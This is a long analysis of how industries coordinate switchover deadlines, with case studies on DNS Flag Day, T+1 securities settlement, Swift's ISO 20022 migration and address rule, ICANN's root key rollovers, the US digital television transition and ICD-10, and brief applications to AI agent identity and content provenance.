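Sometimes a few firms do extra work so that everybody else can keep using an old method. The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Engineers added an extension mechanism to it in 1999, but some servers ignored any query that used it. The makers of resolvers, the software that looks up names for users, therefore programmed them to try again without the extension if a server didn't answer. This made the software more complicated and slowed down some lookups, and the owners of faulty servers had little reason to repair them.

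Any resolver maker that dropped the workaround alone would have taken the blame, because some websites would have stopped working for its users but not for anyone else's. So the makers of four widely used programs, BIND, Unbound, Knot Resolver and PowerDNS Recursor, agreed to remove it from new versions starting on 1 February 2019. Google, Cloudflare and other operators of large public resolvers joined them. Beforehand, the organisers offered an online test that showed domain owners whether their servers would fail.

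The change was less abrupt than its name suggests, because networks that kept their old resolver software also kept the workaround. But the owner of a faulty server now risked losing visitors who used some of the world's largest resolvers. The organisers held a second flag day in October 2020 to deal with oversized DNS messages.

### A rule for choosing

| | ARPANET, 1983 | IPv6 | DNS Flag Day, 2019 |
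|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | Owners of about 200 addresses | Networks, websites and device makers worldwide | A few resolver makers and operators, then owners of faulty servers |
| Did the new method work with the old? | No | No, but most devices could run both | Yes for correct servers, no for faulty ones |
| Who could refuse the old method? | One agency | Nobody for the whole internet | The resolver makers and operators together |
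| Could participants go back? | Yes, host by host | Yes, site by site | Yes, but only by restoring the workaround |
| Outcome | Complete in about six months | Both still running | Workaround gone from new versions |

The choice depends first on compatibility. If the new method works with the old one and benefits a firm that adopts it alone, each firm can switch when it is ready. If firms can run both but gain little until many others have joined, they need a common date for starting the new method, as in World IPv6 Launch, but can retire the old one later.

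When the old method must be retired, the number of organisations that have to act matters more than the number of people affected. DNS Flag Day affected users worldwide, but a handful of software makers and operators could start it. Switching everyone on one day is realistic if one body, or a small group acting together, can refuse the old method and handle late participants individually. The ARPANET's operators did this when roughly a fifth of the addresses needed more time. Without such a body, firms should run both methods and agree in advance on a measurable condition for dropping the old one.

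How much evidence participants need before switching depends on how easily they can switch back. If they can go back within hours, a short trial is a low-risk way to find faults. If they can't, they should rehearse first and then make a formal *go/no-go decision*, which means proceeding or postponing based on evidence of readiness.

Under this rule, platforms that want to preserve content provenance need a common starting date but no flag day, because software that doesn't understand the records can still display the picture. Agent identity is harder because a website that refuses unidentified AI agents will turn away some real customers, and no single body controls the world's websites. But a group of large shops and banks could refuse such agents for four hours, as the ARPANET's operators did with NCP, then let them back in and see which ones had failed.

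## How did US securities markets move to next-day settlement on a single date?

The US securities industry also changed a basic rule on a single date, although it has thousands of firms, many of them rivals, while the ARPANET had one operator and about 200 addresses. Firms had two business days to complete most trades in shares and corporate bonds until Friday 24 May 2024, and one business day from Tuesday 28 May.

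### What happens after a trade

After a buyer and a seller agree on a price, they exchange the securities and the money at *settlement*. The industry calls the day of the trade T, so settlement on the next business day is T+1. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2023), points out that either side may default before settlement, leaving the other to trade again with somebody else, perhaps at a worse price.

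A clearing house, the National Securities Clearing Corporation, takes on much of this risk. Its members pay deposits into a clearing fund in case one of them defaults. The clearing house also nets trades, so a broker that buys 1,000 shares in a company and sells 900 on the same day has to receive only 100.

Netting makes it hard for firms to shorten settlement one at a time. If the broker's sales settled on Wednesday and its purchases on Thursday, it would have to borrow 900 shares for a day. Firms that trade the same share therefore need to change together, though different shares can change on different dates. India's exchanges, for example, moved to T+1 in phases, starting in February 2022.

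Trades by large investors need an extra check. A fund manager may buy 100,000 shares in one order for 20 clients. The manager tells the broker how to divide the shares, and the broker sends back the details of each part. The manager or a custodian, the bank that holds the client's securities, must then agree that the details are correct, which is called *affirmation*. A trade *fails* if one side doesn't deliver the securities or the money on the settlement date, for example because it sent the wrong account details or doesn't have the shares.

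Moving to T+1 cut the time for affirmation especially sharply. The deadline moved from 11:30 a.m. on the day after the trade to 9 p.m. on the day of the trade. For a trade made at 4 p.m., when the New York exchanges close, the time available fell from nineteen and a half hours to five.

### Three years of preparation

The clearing house belongs to the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which the industry owns. In February 2021, after a year of turbulent markets, DTCC published a paper on the benefits of T+1. It then worked with SIFMA, a trade association for brokers, investment banks and asset managers, and ICI, a trade association for investment funds. The three described the project in their *T+1 After Action Report* (2024).

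In December 2021, they published a report on what would have to change. The working group behind it included more than 800 specialists from over 160 firms. The SEC proposed a rule in February 2022, and SIFMA and ICI published an industry playbook that August.

The argument was mostly about the date. The SEC had proposed 31 March 2024, at the end of the Easter weekend, when the exchanges close on Friday but the banks stay open. SIFMA and ICI wanted 3 September, after a three-day bank holiday weekend in both the United States and Canada, to give firms an extra day to install and check their changes. On 15 February 2023, the SEC adopted the rule and chose 28 May, which also followed a three-day weekend, though only in the United States.

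SIFMA "strongly" disagreed, arguing that haste would add risk to a project meant to reduce risk. Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner, also wanted September. But another commissioner, Lizarraga (2023), noted that DTCC had recognised the May date as feasible. Firms had 15 months from the final rule to the cutover, compared with less than six for the previous change, from T+3 to T+2 in September 2017.

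Other countries timed their own switches around the American date. Canada, Mexico, Argentina and Jamaica switched on Monday 27 May and Peru on Tuesday. Jamaica had announced its move only a week earlier.

### From the playbook to the tests

SIFMA and ICI's *T+1 Securities Settlement Industry Implementation Playbook* (2022) has a table that pairs each task with whatever has to come first. Everything in it depends ultimately on the SEC's rule. In shortened form, the sequence runs as follows:

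| Task | What has to come first |
|---|---|
| Each firm plans its changes | The SEC's proposed rule |
| Each firm carries out its plan | The plan itself and the SEC's final rule |
| Firms and their suppliers test their own systems | The changes to those systems |
| Firms test with DTCC | Readiness of both DTCC and the firms |
| Steering committee decides "go" or "no-go" | Test results and a review of overall readiness |
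| Cutover | A "go" decision |
| Review | The cutover |

Firms could gain an extra year to prepare by planning from the proposed rule of February 2022 (the first row), as the playbook advised, instead of waiting for the final version.

According to section 11, the chapter on testing, each firm first had to check internally that its changes worked, that they hadn't broken anything else, and that its systems still worked with those of exchanges and suppliers. The firm then moved on to *round-trip testing*, in which it sent test trades through DTCC's systems and checked what came back.

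DTCC ran its testing window from 14 August 2023 to 31 May 2024, three days after the cutover. DTCC's *Industry’s T+1 Testing Window Opens* (2023) describes 21 two-week cycles, with the exchanges Cboe and Nasdaq and the options clearing house OCC also taking part. Firms could follow a trade from affirmation to settlement, rehearse for holidays, share splits and takeover offers, and practise recovering from breakdowns. They could join as many cycles as they liked. DTCC also ran a second test system on the old T+2 timetable so firms could keep testing unrelated changes.

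Testing was voluntary. DTCC's *Early Indicators Point to T+1 Testing Success* (2023) reports that all 30 of the clearing house's largest clients had started by the end of the first week. Clients of DTCC's depository, which holds the securities, were slower. Seven of the largest ten had started, but probably only three of the next 20. (DTCC gives the second figure as 15% of the largest 30, but that would be fewer than the seven already counted, so it probably means 15% of the next 20.) The TRADE's *T+1 testing progressing well despite “minor setup issues,” finds DTCC* reports that, after ten cycles, a DTCC executive told a webinar there had been "minor setup issues" but no "showstopper". The organisers' review gives no final count of the firms that tested.

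The review also does not mention the go/no-go decision. The steering committee probably could not have chosen "no-go", because only the SEC could move the legal date. The readiness figures might have justified a delay. In January 2024, DTCC (2024) recommended that firms affirm at least 90% of trades by 9 p.m. on the trade date, but two weeks before the cutover, the latest monthly figure was 83.5%.

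### The double settlement day

Trades made on Friday 24 May still had two business days to settle, while those made on Tuesday 28 May had one. Monday was a holiday, so both sets fell due on Wednesday 29 May, which the industry called the *double settlement day*. Double volumes already occurred on the old timetable around holidays such as Columbus Day, so this was less alarming than it sounds. Firms had used those earlier volumes to plan their stress tests.

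SIFMA ran a command centre from 24 to 31 May with help from ICI and DTCC. The organisers had set it up in August 2023 to collect problems, report firms' progress and publish updates. During the cutover, it held regular calls with firms, suppliers and representatives of the other countries that were switching, and separate calls for regulators. From 28 to 30 May, it kept a conference line open continuously for over 48 hours, where firms with problems could reach the right person at DTCC or a supplier.

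DTCC had also prepared for system failures. In the spring, it worked through hypothetical outages with a group of investors, brokers and custodians to see what each would do.

### The results

Firms affirmed trades much faster after the cutover than before it:

| Trades affirmed by 9 p.m. on the trade date | January 2024 | April 2024 | After the cutover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trades | 73% | 83.5% | Nearly 95% |
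| Prime brokers, which serve hedge funds | 81% | 92% | 98% |
| Fund managers using automatic matching | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| Custodians, or managers affirming for themselves | 51% | 62% | 88% |

Much of the improvement came late. The overall rate rose by only two percentage points between January and March, to 75%, then by more than eight points in April. DTCC (2024) attributes April's rise partly to prime brokers that began affirming trades in real time. DTCC also added 59 fund managers to its automatic service that month.

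The low January rate understates how prepared firms were to meet the new deadline. A custodian that affirmed a trade at 10 a.m. the next day was still on time under the old deadline and had little reason to hurry. So some of the later improvement came from firms doing a familiar job sooner.

Failed trades did not become more common. In the clearing house's netting system, 1.9% of deliveries failed on the first day. In July, an average of 2.12% failed within that system and 3.31% outside it, both in line with the averages under T+2.

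The clearing fund shrank to $9.8 billion, $3.0 billion (23%) below its average over the previous three months and $2.4 billion (20%) below the previous month's figure. Shorter settlement should reduce the fund, because members have fewer unsettled trades at any moment. But the fund also varies with trading volumes and price swings, and the organisers did not adjust for these.

### How far the success story holds up

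The organisers reviewed their own project, and most of these numbers come from DTCC. The fail rates are still probably reliable, because firms left waiting for securities or money would have noticed a large increase. But problems among smaller groups may not show up in a national average. Before the change, SIFMA and ICI noted that European and Asian firms appeared to match and settle their trades less reliably. The review has no figures by region or firm size.

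The new timetable threatened to cause more problems for foreign investors. The 9 p.m. deadline in New York is 2 a.m. in London, and a European investor has to obtain dollars as well as affirm the trade. Before the move, EFAMA, the European fund managers' association, warned of difficulties with currency, securities lending and exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares.

The most useful independent account comes from Jim Goldie of the fund manager Invesco. At a hearing held by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, Goldie said that Invesco had no breaches or problems with currency or securities lending, though its work had become more complex. Markets Media also reports him saying that European funds face a new cost because they have to pay for American shares after one day, while their own investors still have two days to pay. Someone has to provide the money for the extra day, and investors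 pay for it through a wider gap between the fund's buying and selling prices. Invesco is a large firm, and smaller ones may have found the change harder.

The evidence on currency trading is mostly indirect. Many banks settle currency trades through a service called CLS, and some investors feared they would miss its deadline of 6 p.m. in New York, which is midnight in Paris. CLS couldn't change its process before the cutover. SIFMA, ICI and DTCC reported that CLS's trading volumes afterward were in line with past trends. That suggests investors did not abandon the service, but volumes don't show whether they paid worse exchange rates or kept dollars in reserve.

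Less is known about securities lending. An owner that sells shares while they are on loan has to recall them in time for settlement. The industry recommended 11:59 p.m. on the trade date as the cutoff for recalls. The organisers acknowledge that T+1 affected recalls significantly, but their review contains no figures on how many borrowers returned shares late.

One estimate puts the total cost at $30 billion, but it is third-hand. PostTrade 360's *Automation and data quality of mission critical concern post T+1* describes a study that quotes a Bloomberg analysis. If the figure is even roughly right, the smaller clearing fund cannot justify the expense. At 5% interest, having $3.0 billion less tied up saves firms about $150 million a year, so recovering $30 billion would take 200 years. The case for T+1 would have to rest on cheaper processing and lower losses in a crisis, and the organisers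 did not estimate the value of either.

### What made a single date possible

The industry had already shortened settlement from five days to three in 1995 and from three to two in 2017, and it had used a playbook and a testing programme for the 2017 change too. Moving to next-day settlement (T+1) therefore meant doing familiar things faster, with many of the same systems and counterparts. By contrast, the organisers say same-day settlement would require a "fundamental reinvention" of products and processes, and they oppose moving the whole market to it for now. Content provenance and agent identity resemble that harder change, because many of the firms involved would be doing something for the first time.

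Because DTCC sits in the middle of the market, each of the working group's 160 firms needed only one connection to test. Testing with every other firm would have required 12,720 separate pairings. DTCC could also change the affirmation deadline, see which firms were using the test system, and measure progress from its own records. No comparable central system handles AI-generated images, so although AI companies could copy the playbook fairly easily, somebody would have to build a shared test system.

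The effect of the SEC's rule is harder to isolate, because the SEC adopted a rule for all three American changes. DTCC and the trade associations had started work on T+1 before the SEC proposed anything, so the rule wasn't needed to start the project. But SIFMA told the SEC that custodians and other service providers would not begin planning until there was a final rule. Two months after DTCC recommended a 90% affirmation rate, the rate was only 75%, which also suggests that a recommendation had limited force.

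The rule also required brokers to adopt agreements or policies designed to complete affirmation by the end of the trade date. Industry groups asked for more time on this requirement so that firms could concentrate on the move to T+1 first. The SEC refused because the two changes involved many of the same systems.

### Europe's move in October 2027

The EU, the UK and Switzerland plan to move to T+1 in October 2027 (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK and Europe enter final year before T+1 settlement transition*). The EU has set its date, 11 October, in law. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, ESMA preferred this date to the first Monday of the month, which falls just after the end of a quarter. European firms will have an ordinary weekend to make the change, without the extra day that the American industry considered so important. They will also have a double settlement day on Tuesday 12 October, when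 trades from the previous Friday and Monday both fall due.

Europe has copied the US by setting a binding date and having an industry committee work out the details. It is also tightening the steps between trade and settlement. ESMA (2025) proposed that firms send allocations, the instructions for dividing a trade among clients, on the trade date and in a machine-readable format.

The main difference is that the EU has split the work into two deadlines. ESMA's *Statement on T+1 preparations* (2026) sets out the first, on 7 December 2026, for faster and more standardised allocations and confirmations. The remaining requirements, which apply from 11 October 2027, include sending settlement instructions early enough and, for the depositories that hold securities, offering functions such as partial delivery when a seller doesn't have all the shares. European firms will have ten months to find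 and fix problems with the first step before settlement time shrinks, whereas American firms had to meet the new affirmation and settlement requirements on the same day.

They may need it because Europe's markets are more fragmented. The EU has many depositories and clearing houses, so no single company can coordinate testing as DTCC did. ESMA tells each firm to check the readiness of its clients, brokers, custodians and suppliers as well as its own, since "no one can be ready in isolation". It also warns that other firms may be less willing to trade with those that repeatedly settle late.

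Preparations are uneven. *Firms accelerate preparations for the T+1 transition next year, survey finds*, from Asset Servicing Times, reports a 2026 survey in which 83% of firms were preparing for the change but only 58% had formal plans. The second figure had more than doubled in six months. *DTCC warns of European settlement risks ahead of T+1 transition* (Jakubowski, 2026) describes later research by DTCC and ValueExchange, the firm behind that survey, which found that 68% of firms still matched some trades by hand. DTCC sells automatic matching, so it has an interest in publicizing the problem. The figure also doesn't show how many trades each firm matches by hand, and a firm that does this for a few unusual trades faces much less risk than one that does it for most trades.

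## Why did one change to bank payment messages succeed in 2025 and the next one stall in 2026?

Banks that send money across borders also have a central network, Swift, which has recently attempted two joint changes. In November 2025, it retired an old message format on schedule. In August 2026, eleven weeks before the deadline, it postponed a seemingly smaller change, a rule about how to write postal addresses.

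### The old and new formats

Swift is a member-owned cooperative that carries messages between more than 11,500 institutions. It does not hold or move money. When a company in Ohio pays a supplier in Kenya, for example, the company's bank sends a message, often through other banks, with the names of the payer and recipient and the amount. Each bank adjusts its accounts to match.

For decades, these messages used a format called MT, short for "message type", in which several facts may share one field of free text. The new format, ISO 20022, is an international standard that can give each fact its own labelled field, so software can find a town or an invoice number directly.

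### A slow start and a late rush

The banking industry chose ISO 20022 for cross-border payments in 2018. Swift first planned to introduce it in November 2021, then moved the start to late 2022 and finally to March 2023. It still planned to end the coexistence period in November 2025, so the delays shortened that period from four years to two years and eight months.

During that period, a bank could send the new format without checking whether the recipient could read it, because Swift offered recipients a copy in the old format, embedded in the new message. This removed the risk of switching first, but it also let other banks delay. According to Swift's *ISO 20022 end of coexistence* (2025), a presentation for banks, more than 6,300 institutions were receiving the new messages in August 2025, but only about half as many were sending them.

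Banks took 29 months to move the first 54% of payment instructions to the new format, then moved another 43% in about three months. In February 2025, nearly two years into the period when banks could use either format, only 35% of instructions used the new one. The share rose to 54% in August. On 24 November, the first working day after the cutover, it was 97%, according to Swift's *Global financial community completes switch to ISO 20022* (2025).

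By August 2026, Swift put the figure at more than 98%. Swift did not define the figure, but it probably excludes old messages that Swift had converted. Swift now converts or rejects every old-format payment instruction between banks, so a count that included conversions should be almost 100%. The November announcement also mentioned the 97% separately from the "remaining" old messages that needed conversion. If both figures exclude conversions, banks were still sending up to 2% of instructions in the old format nine months after its official end.

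The new format also caused some problems. The Payments Market Practice Group brings together bankers from many countries to agree on how to use Swift's messages. In March 2026, it reported that banks were confusing the message that returns a payment with the one that rejects it, and staff then had to sort out the cases by hand (PMPG, 2026). Swift's rules also allowed a space at the start or end of a field, while T2, the euro area's system for large payments, did not.

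### What happened to banks that were late

Swift prepared for late banks before the cutover. From July 2025, a bank could send old-format messages to itself in a test system and see whether Swift could convert them. It could also request sample messages from an automated test partner, so it didn't need to find another bank that was free to test with.

On 22 November, Swift began rejecting five types of old message outright. Four bundled several payments together, and the fifth carried extra details about what a payment was for. Senders had to correct and resend any rejected message. Swift warned that it could not tell them why a conversion had failed because it could not see the details of an instruction.

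Swift converted the other common types automatically, and banks could not opt out. The converter followed fixed rules for moving each field of the old message into the new one, regardless of its contents, so untidy messages could fail. PMPG's *Managing the End-of-Coexistence* (2025) lists reasons for rejection as minor as a double slash in an account number, and estimates that at least 1% of the messages would fail. If traffic in November was similar to August's, banks were sending about 130,000 old-format messages a day just after the cutover, and about 1,300 of them would have failed.

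Since January 2026, Swift has charged for conversion and warned that the price could rise. It also began charging recipients for the embedded copies, so banks that no longer needed them had to opt out by mid-December to avoid paying. PMPG told banks not to treat conversion as a fallback plan, but in practice it was one, because a bank that missed the deadline faced fees and some failed payments but could still send most of its payments.

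### The address rule

The address rule covered what banks put in the new messages. Swift's members decided in 2023 to stop accepting postal addresses written entirely as free text, and set the date for 14 November 2026. From then on, a sender would have to put at least the town and country in their own fields. Swift's *Unstructured address data is being removed. Are you ready?* illustrates the two choices. A *fully structured* address has a separate field for each part, such as the street, building number and postcode. A *hybrid* address has separate fields for the town and country, but can leave the rest in up to two lines of text.

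The main purpose is to help software check payments against sanctions lists. A country field lets a program distinguish Havana, Cuba, from Havana, Florida, which is hard to do from a line of free text.

During the move to the ISO 20022 format, banks could put their old free-text addresses into the new messages. According to EPCOR (2026), a payments association, the US central bank temporarily relaxed its address requirements in September 2024 to support the move on Fedwire, its system for large payments. So the format change succeeded partly because banks had put off some of the harder work.

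In March 2026, about 65% of payment messages still contained free-text addresses. Swift said in *ISO 20022 milestone for November 2026* (2026) that it could not develop a fallback this time because address information "must be sourced at origin", so the deadline "must be adhered to". A consultant quoted by Payment Expert (2026) said that about 61% of messages still contained free-text addresses in April.

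On 27 August, Swift postponed all the payments changes planned for November, including some unrelated to addresses. It said that large parts of the industry, in every region, could not meet the address rule, and that several national banking communities had formally asked for more time. It promised an update on the rule by December at the latest. On 1 December, its public guidance still included no new date.

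The adoption figures alone do not explain why Swift postponed one change and not the other:

| Time relative to the deadline | Still in the old format, 2025 | Still using free-text addresses, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight to nine months before | 65% | About 65% |
| Three to four months before | 46% | 58% for payers, 59% for payees |
| One month before | No figure | 47% for payers, 50% for payees |
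| First working day after | 3% | Postponed |

The columns measure somewhat different things, and the last address figures date from October, after the postponement. Still, the two changes were about equally far along eight or nine months before their deadlines. The address change then fell behind, though banks might have caught up in another late rush. Swift could wait and see in 2025 because it could convert most of what late banks sent. In 2026, a payment with a free-text address would have failed, and no one could know in August whether that would affect 3% of customer payments or 40%.

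### What a converter can and cannot do

A converter can rearrange information but cannot supply information that nobody collected, and many addresses fall somewhere between these two cases. If a message contains only "55 Mark Lane", no software can be sure of the town. "55 Mark Lane, London, EC3R 7NE" contains the information without labels, and a program could probably recognise the town and work out the country from the postcode. Without the postcode, it might have to decide between London in England and London in Ontario.

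IntellectEU, one of the companies that sell software for such cases, advises banks to test the software's accuracy on real data and identify the records that need further checks. This is sensible because a wrong guess about the country could block a lawful payment or let a forbidden one through. A bank can ask its customer about doubtful cases, but Swift can't, because it sits in the middle of the network and doesn't deal with that customer.

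Swift also had no convenient place to put a converter. According to PMPG's minutes, the sending bank's own connection software checks each message against the rules, so a message with a free-text address would never have reached the network. This obstacle came from the system's design, and Swift could have avoided it by keeping free-text addresses valid for longer, perhaps for a fee. The postponement did keep them valid, but without a fee.

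Swift's figures do not show how many free-text addresses include a recognisable town and country, so it is hard to judge how much missing information matters. Comparing payers with payees helps a little, because a bank normally knows its own customer's address, while the payee is often a customer of another bank. If missing information were the whole problem, payers' addresses should have been nearly ready. Of the addresses that banks supplied in October, however, about 49% of payers' and 57% of payees' were still free text. The higher figure for payees fits the lesson, but the payers' figure suggests that banks also had a lot of work left on their own records.

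The Bank of England is phasing in data requirements on CHAPS, Britain's system for large payments. The Bank of England's *ISO 20022* sets out a requirement to include purpose codes, which show what a payment is for. This requirement has applied to payments between financial institutions and to property transactions since May 2025, but will not apply to all payments until November 2027. Financial institutions know the purpose of their own payments, so they could start without waiting for most of their customers to provide that information.

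The same limit applies to AI agents, because no converter could work out what a user had allowed an agent to do if nobody had recorded it. A schedule for agent identity would therefore need a date for developers to start recording permissions, well before the date when websites start refusing agents that lack these records.

### Other explanations for the delay

Banks' dependence on corporate customers is closely related to the missing information, but it would have caused trouble even if every address had been on file. Banks could make most of the format change themselves, with help from their software suppliers. Betaalvereniging Nederland's *Payment orders with unstructured address data will be rejected* indicates that some large companies were still sending their banks instructions in the old format in 2026. For the address change, companies had to find their suppliers' towns and countries,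 store them in separate fields in their accounting software and pass them to the bank. PYMNTS's *ISO 20022’s Next Phase Stalled by Corporate Data Gaps* points out that an address stored as a line of text works well on an invoice, so a company had little reason of its own to change it.

The work reached even further in some industries. *Fedwire's November ISO 20022 Update Will Change How the Mortgage Industry Handles Wire Instructions* (Liput) told American mortgage lenders, settlement agents and title companies that they would have to rethink how they prepared payment instructions. Few of these firms take part in Swift's committees, and Swift cannot charge them for being late.

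Many firms also expected a delay. In March, PMPG blamed the slow progress partly on "persistent rumors" of a postponement. The rumours were reasonable because Swift had already postponed the start of the format change twice and moved another November 2026 requirement, on cancelling payments, to November 2027. A firm that expects a delay saves money by waiting, and if enough firms wait, the delay becomes necessary.

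But adoption sped up once the delay was official. Between July and October, the share of payments with free-text addresses fell by about 12 percentage points for payers and 10 for payees, compared with only about six between March and July. Many firms had probably scheduled their changes for the autumn and kept to their plans. So expecting a delay may have slowed some firms, but it is unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

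Banks may also have had too little time. They could use fully structured addresses throughout, but the easier hybrid form was not available until the weekend of the format cutover, as PMPG and HVPS+'s *Global Call to Action* had announced, which left less than a year to adopt it. Many banks had moved to the new format in the few months before that weekend, so the same staff may have gone straight from one project to the other.

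Finally, payment systems had deliberately aligned their deadlines. The European Payments Council, which writes the rules for ordinary euro transfers, had moved its address deadline by a week to match Swift's. The shared dates spared banks from supporting different rules on different systems, but a bank that wasn't ready would have had trouble with domestic and foreign payments at the same time. Swift said banking communities had also asked their domestic systems for more time.

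The links also spread the postponement. On the day of Swift's announcement, Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Important notice* (2026) moved the Fedwire release to November 2027, citing the need to stay aligned. The Bank of England also postponed its whole release and expects to make the changes in November 2027.

The euro area's central banks instead decided on 4 September to go ahead with their planned releases on 28 November, two weeks later than scheduled, according to a notice quoted in Clearstream's *T2S and CEU Releases* (2026). In July, Deutsche Bundesbank's *Information on release TIPS R2026.NOV* (2026) had listed the removal of free-text addresses among the changes to the euro system for instant payments. It is unclear from the September notice whether that change was still planned. Complying was easier in Europe, though, because addresses are optional for euro payments within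 the European Economic Area, so a sender without a structured address could leave the address out.

The dependence on customers explains the most, including why banks were late despite three years' notice and why neither Swift nor the banks could solve the problem quickly. The linked dates are a better explanation of how the delay spread than of why it was needed.

### The cost to firms that were ready

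Firms that had prepared did not lose all their work, because structured addresses already pass through Swift's network. Swift and the central banks urged everyone to keep preparing. The Bank of England added that firms keeping to the original timetable would find any remaining gaps in time to fix them.

But some of the benefit depends on other firms. A bank that sends structured addresses still receives free-text ones from firms that haven't switched, so it has to keep the software and staff that handle them. *SWIFT postpones November changes* (2026), by the German consultancy DPS, warns that banks that had fully adapted to structured addresses might have to make further changes at short notice to keep accepting free-text ones.

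Firms waiting for other changes also lost time. The Bank of England said in *Delay to the November 2026 RTGS standards release* (2026) that separating the address rule from the rest so late would have created new risks. Swift did separate the securities changes, but moved them from November 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. Firms need some of these changes for Europe's move to next-day settlement in October 2027, so they now have a few months less to test them.

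Prepared firms may also be slower to act next time. A bank that spent money to meet the November date now knows that a less careful competitor faced no penalty, and that a deadline Swift had called firm in March no longer applied by the end of August.

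## What makes a deadline hold or slip?

The share of unready participants does not by itself decide whether a deadline holds, although Swift did postpone its address rule because too many banks were unready. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, postponed a change of security key in 2017 when about 5% of the systems that reported their status were unready, then went ahead a year later with about 5% still unready. Deadlines for American television and medical coding also slipped and then held. The EU has now postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, and nobody yet knows whether the new dates will hold.

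### The internet's root key

Resolvers are the programs that look up domain names for users. Many of them detect forged answers by checking their digital signatures, and every check ultimately depends on one key, which ICANN manages. Each of these resolvers needs its own copy of that key. If ICANN signs with a new key and a resolver has only the old one, the resolver rejects genuine answers as forgeries, and its users gradually lose access to websites.

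Most resolvers can update themselves. ICANN publishes the new key alongside the old one, and a resolver trusts it after seeing it continuously for 30 days. ICANN published a new key in July 2017 and planned to start signing with it on 11 October.

Until that year, nobody could tell from outside which keys a resolver had. A new protocol let resolvers report this, and in late August Verisign told ICANN that 6–8% of those reporting had only the old key, according to its *Root Zone KSK Rollover is Postponed*. ICANN says about 12,000 addresses sent reports in September, and about 5% of them had only the old key. On 27 September, two weeks before the change was due, ICANN postponed it. Its announcement said the change could affect 750 million people, but that figure counted everyone whose resolver checked signatures, not just those likely to lose service.

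ICANN then tried to find the unready systems. Larson, its vice-president of research, reported that staff had tried to contact the operators of 500 addresses and received replies for roughly 100. Of those, 60% were in ranges used by devices whose addresses change, such as home routers, and about 25% were passing on reports from another machine. ICANN still couldn't say how many people were at risk, so it dropped the idea of an early 2018 date and asked network operators to suggest criteria for going ahead.

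The share of reporting addresses with only the old key then rose to 20% before falling in May 2018, according to APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018). *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the problem to one company's virtual private network (VPN) software, which contained a copy of the old key. The company released updates, and the number of warnings fell sharply.

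The reports showed the self-reported keys for each address but not how many people depended on it, so one person's laptop counted as much as a resolver with a million users. They also left out older software that didn't support the new protocol, which was probably the software most likely to be out of date.

ICANN made the change on 11 October 2018. Its design team had recommended reversing it if at least 0.5% of internet users were suffering harm after 72 hours. APNIC, which runs small tests inside online advertisements, found 35 networks where the number of users with signature checks had fallen by at least a third. These networks served about 0.5% of users. Their overall audience fell by 46%, which suggests the change affected about 0.24% of all users. APNIC couldn't confirm the cause in each network, but at the Irish provider EIR, which had a widely reported outage, the number of advertisements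 shown fell by more than half.

Müller and colleagues found few lasting failures among the 35,719 resolvers they observed. The largest problem came later, and no one had planned for it. Some outdated resolvers kept requesting the root's keys, and daily key requests to two of the root's 13 server systems rose from 15 million before the change to over a billion in March 2019. The requests fell sharply when ICANN removed the old key.

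ICANN had planned to change the key every three years. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that the pandemic and a replacement of the hardware that stores the keys delayed the next change. This time ICANN published the new key in January 2025, 21 months before the change, and by July 2026 more than 95% of reporting resolvers had it.

The change took place as planned on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN said it was assessing reports that some systems were affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German newsletter Domain Brief, reported no known major outages, but did report that one administrator's older mail servers had stopped delivering messages.

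Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, tested a one-year-old ASUS router and found that its latest official software, released at the end of August, had only the old key. Reddit's main address worked, but the addresses that supply its pictures did not. A version of the router's software maintained by volunteers had included the new key since February. Owners who installed every official update could still lose service because the manufacturer had missed a date announced long before.

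### Digital television in the United States

The US Congress told television stations to end analogue broadcasts by the end of 2006, but let them continue in any market where fewer than 85% of households could receive digital signals. The country was far below that level, so Congress replaced the conditional date with a fixed one, 17 February 2009.

Households with cable or satellite service had little to do. Those that used an old television with an aerial needed a converter box, and the government offered each household two $40 coupons towards the cost.

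The commercial stations in Wilmington, North Carolina, switched to digital broadcasting early, on 8 September 2008. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, received fewer than 2,000 calls in the first five days from a market of about 180,000 households. Some callers had a converter but hadn't set it to scan for channels. Others had lost a station because its digital signal covered a different area. A survey of converter ownership alone would have missed both problems. But Wilmington had received unusually heavy publicity and help from FCC staff, so the low number of calls was weak evidence about the rest of the country.

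In early January 2009, the coupon programme reached its spending limit and started a waiting list, which soon grew to millions of requests. In mid-January, Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, estimated that 6.5 million households, or 5.7%, were completely unready. Barack Obama's incoming administration asked for a delay. Congress moved the deadline to 12 June, and Obama signed the law six days before the old date. Congress also provided another $650 million for coupons.

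Stations could choose whether to delay, and more than a third had ended analogue broadcasts by 17 February. The country therefore switched in stages instead of on a single date, which gave the FCC a chance to deal with some of the problems before June.

| Time | Households completely unready, according to Nielsen |
|---|---|
| Mid-January 2009 | 6.5 million |
| Mid-February, the original deadline | About 5 million |
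| Just before 12 June | 2.8 million |
| End of August | About 0.7 million |

On 12 June, the FCC's helpline received more than 300,000 calls, but Congress did not postpone the change again.

Nielsen's figures suggest that the extra time helped less than the overall fall in unready households implies. About 1.5 million households got ready in the month before the original deadline, when many still expected it to hold. After the postponement, the pace fell to roughly 600,000 a month. The remaining households may have been harder to reach, and some were waiting for coupons. But about 2 million more got ready within three months of losing their signals, so many households unready in February would probably have acted quickly if the date had held.

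### Medical codes

American doctors and hospitals put a code for each diagnosis on the bills they send to insurers. The change from ICD-9 to ICD-10, a newer edition of the international classification of diseases, raised the number of diagnosis codes from about 14,000 to 68,000. Doctors, hospitals and insurers had to switch together, because an insurer couldn't pay a bill if it couldn't read the codes.

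In January 2009, the US health department set a deadline of 1 October 2013 for the change, and later postponed it by a year. In February 2014, Marilyn Tavenner, who ran the federal agency in charge of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, told a conference there would be no more delays. About a month later, Congress passed a law on doctors' pay that included a short provision banning the change before October 2015. The department then chose 1 October 2015.

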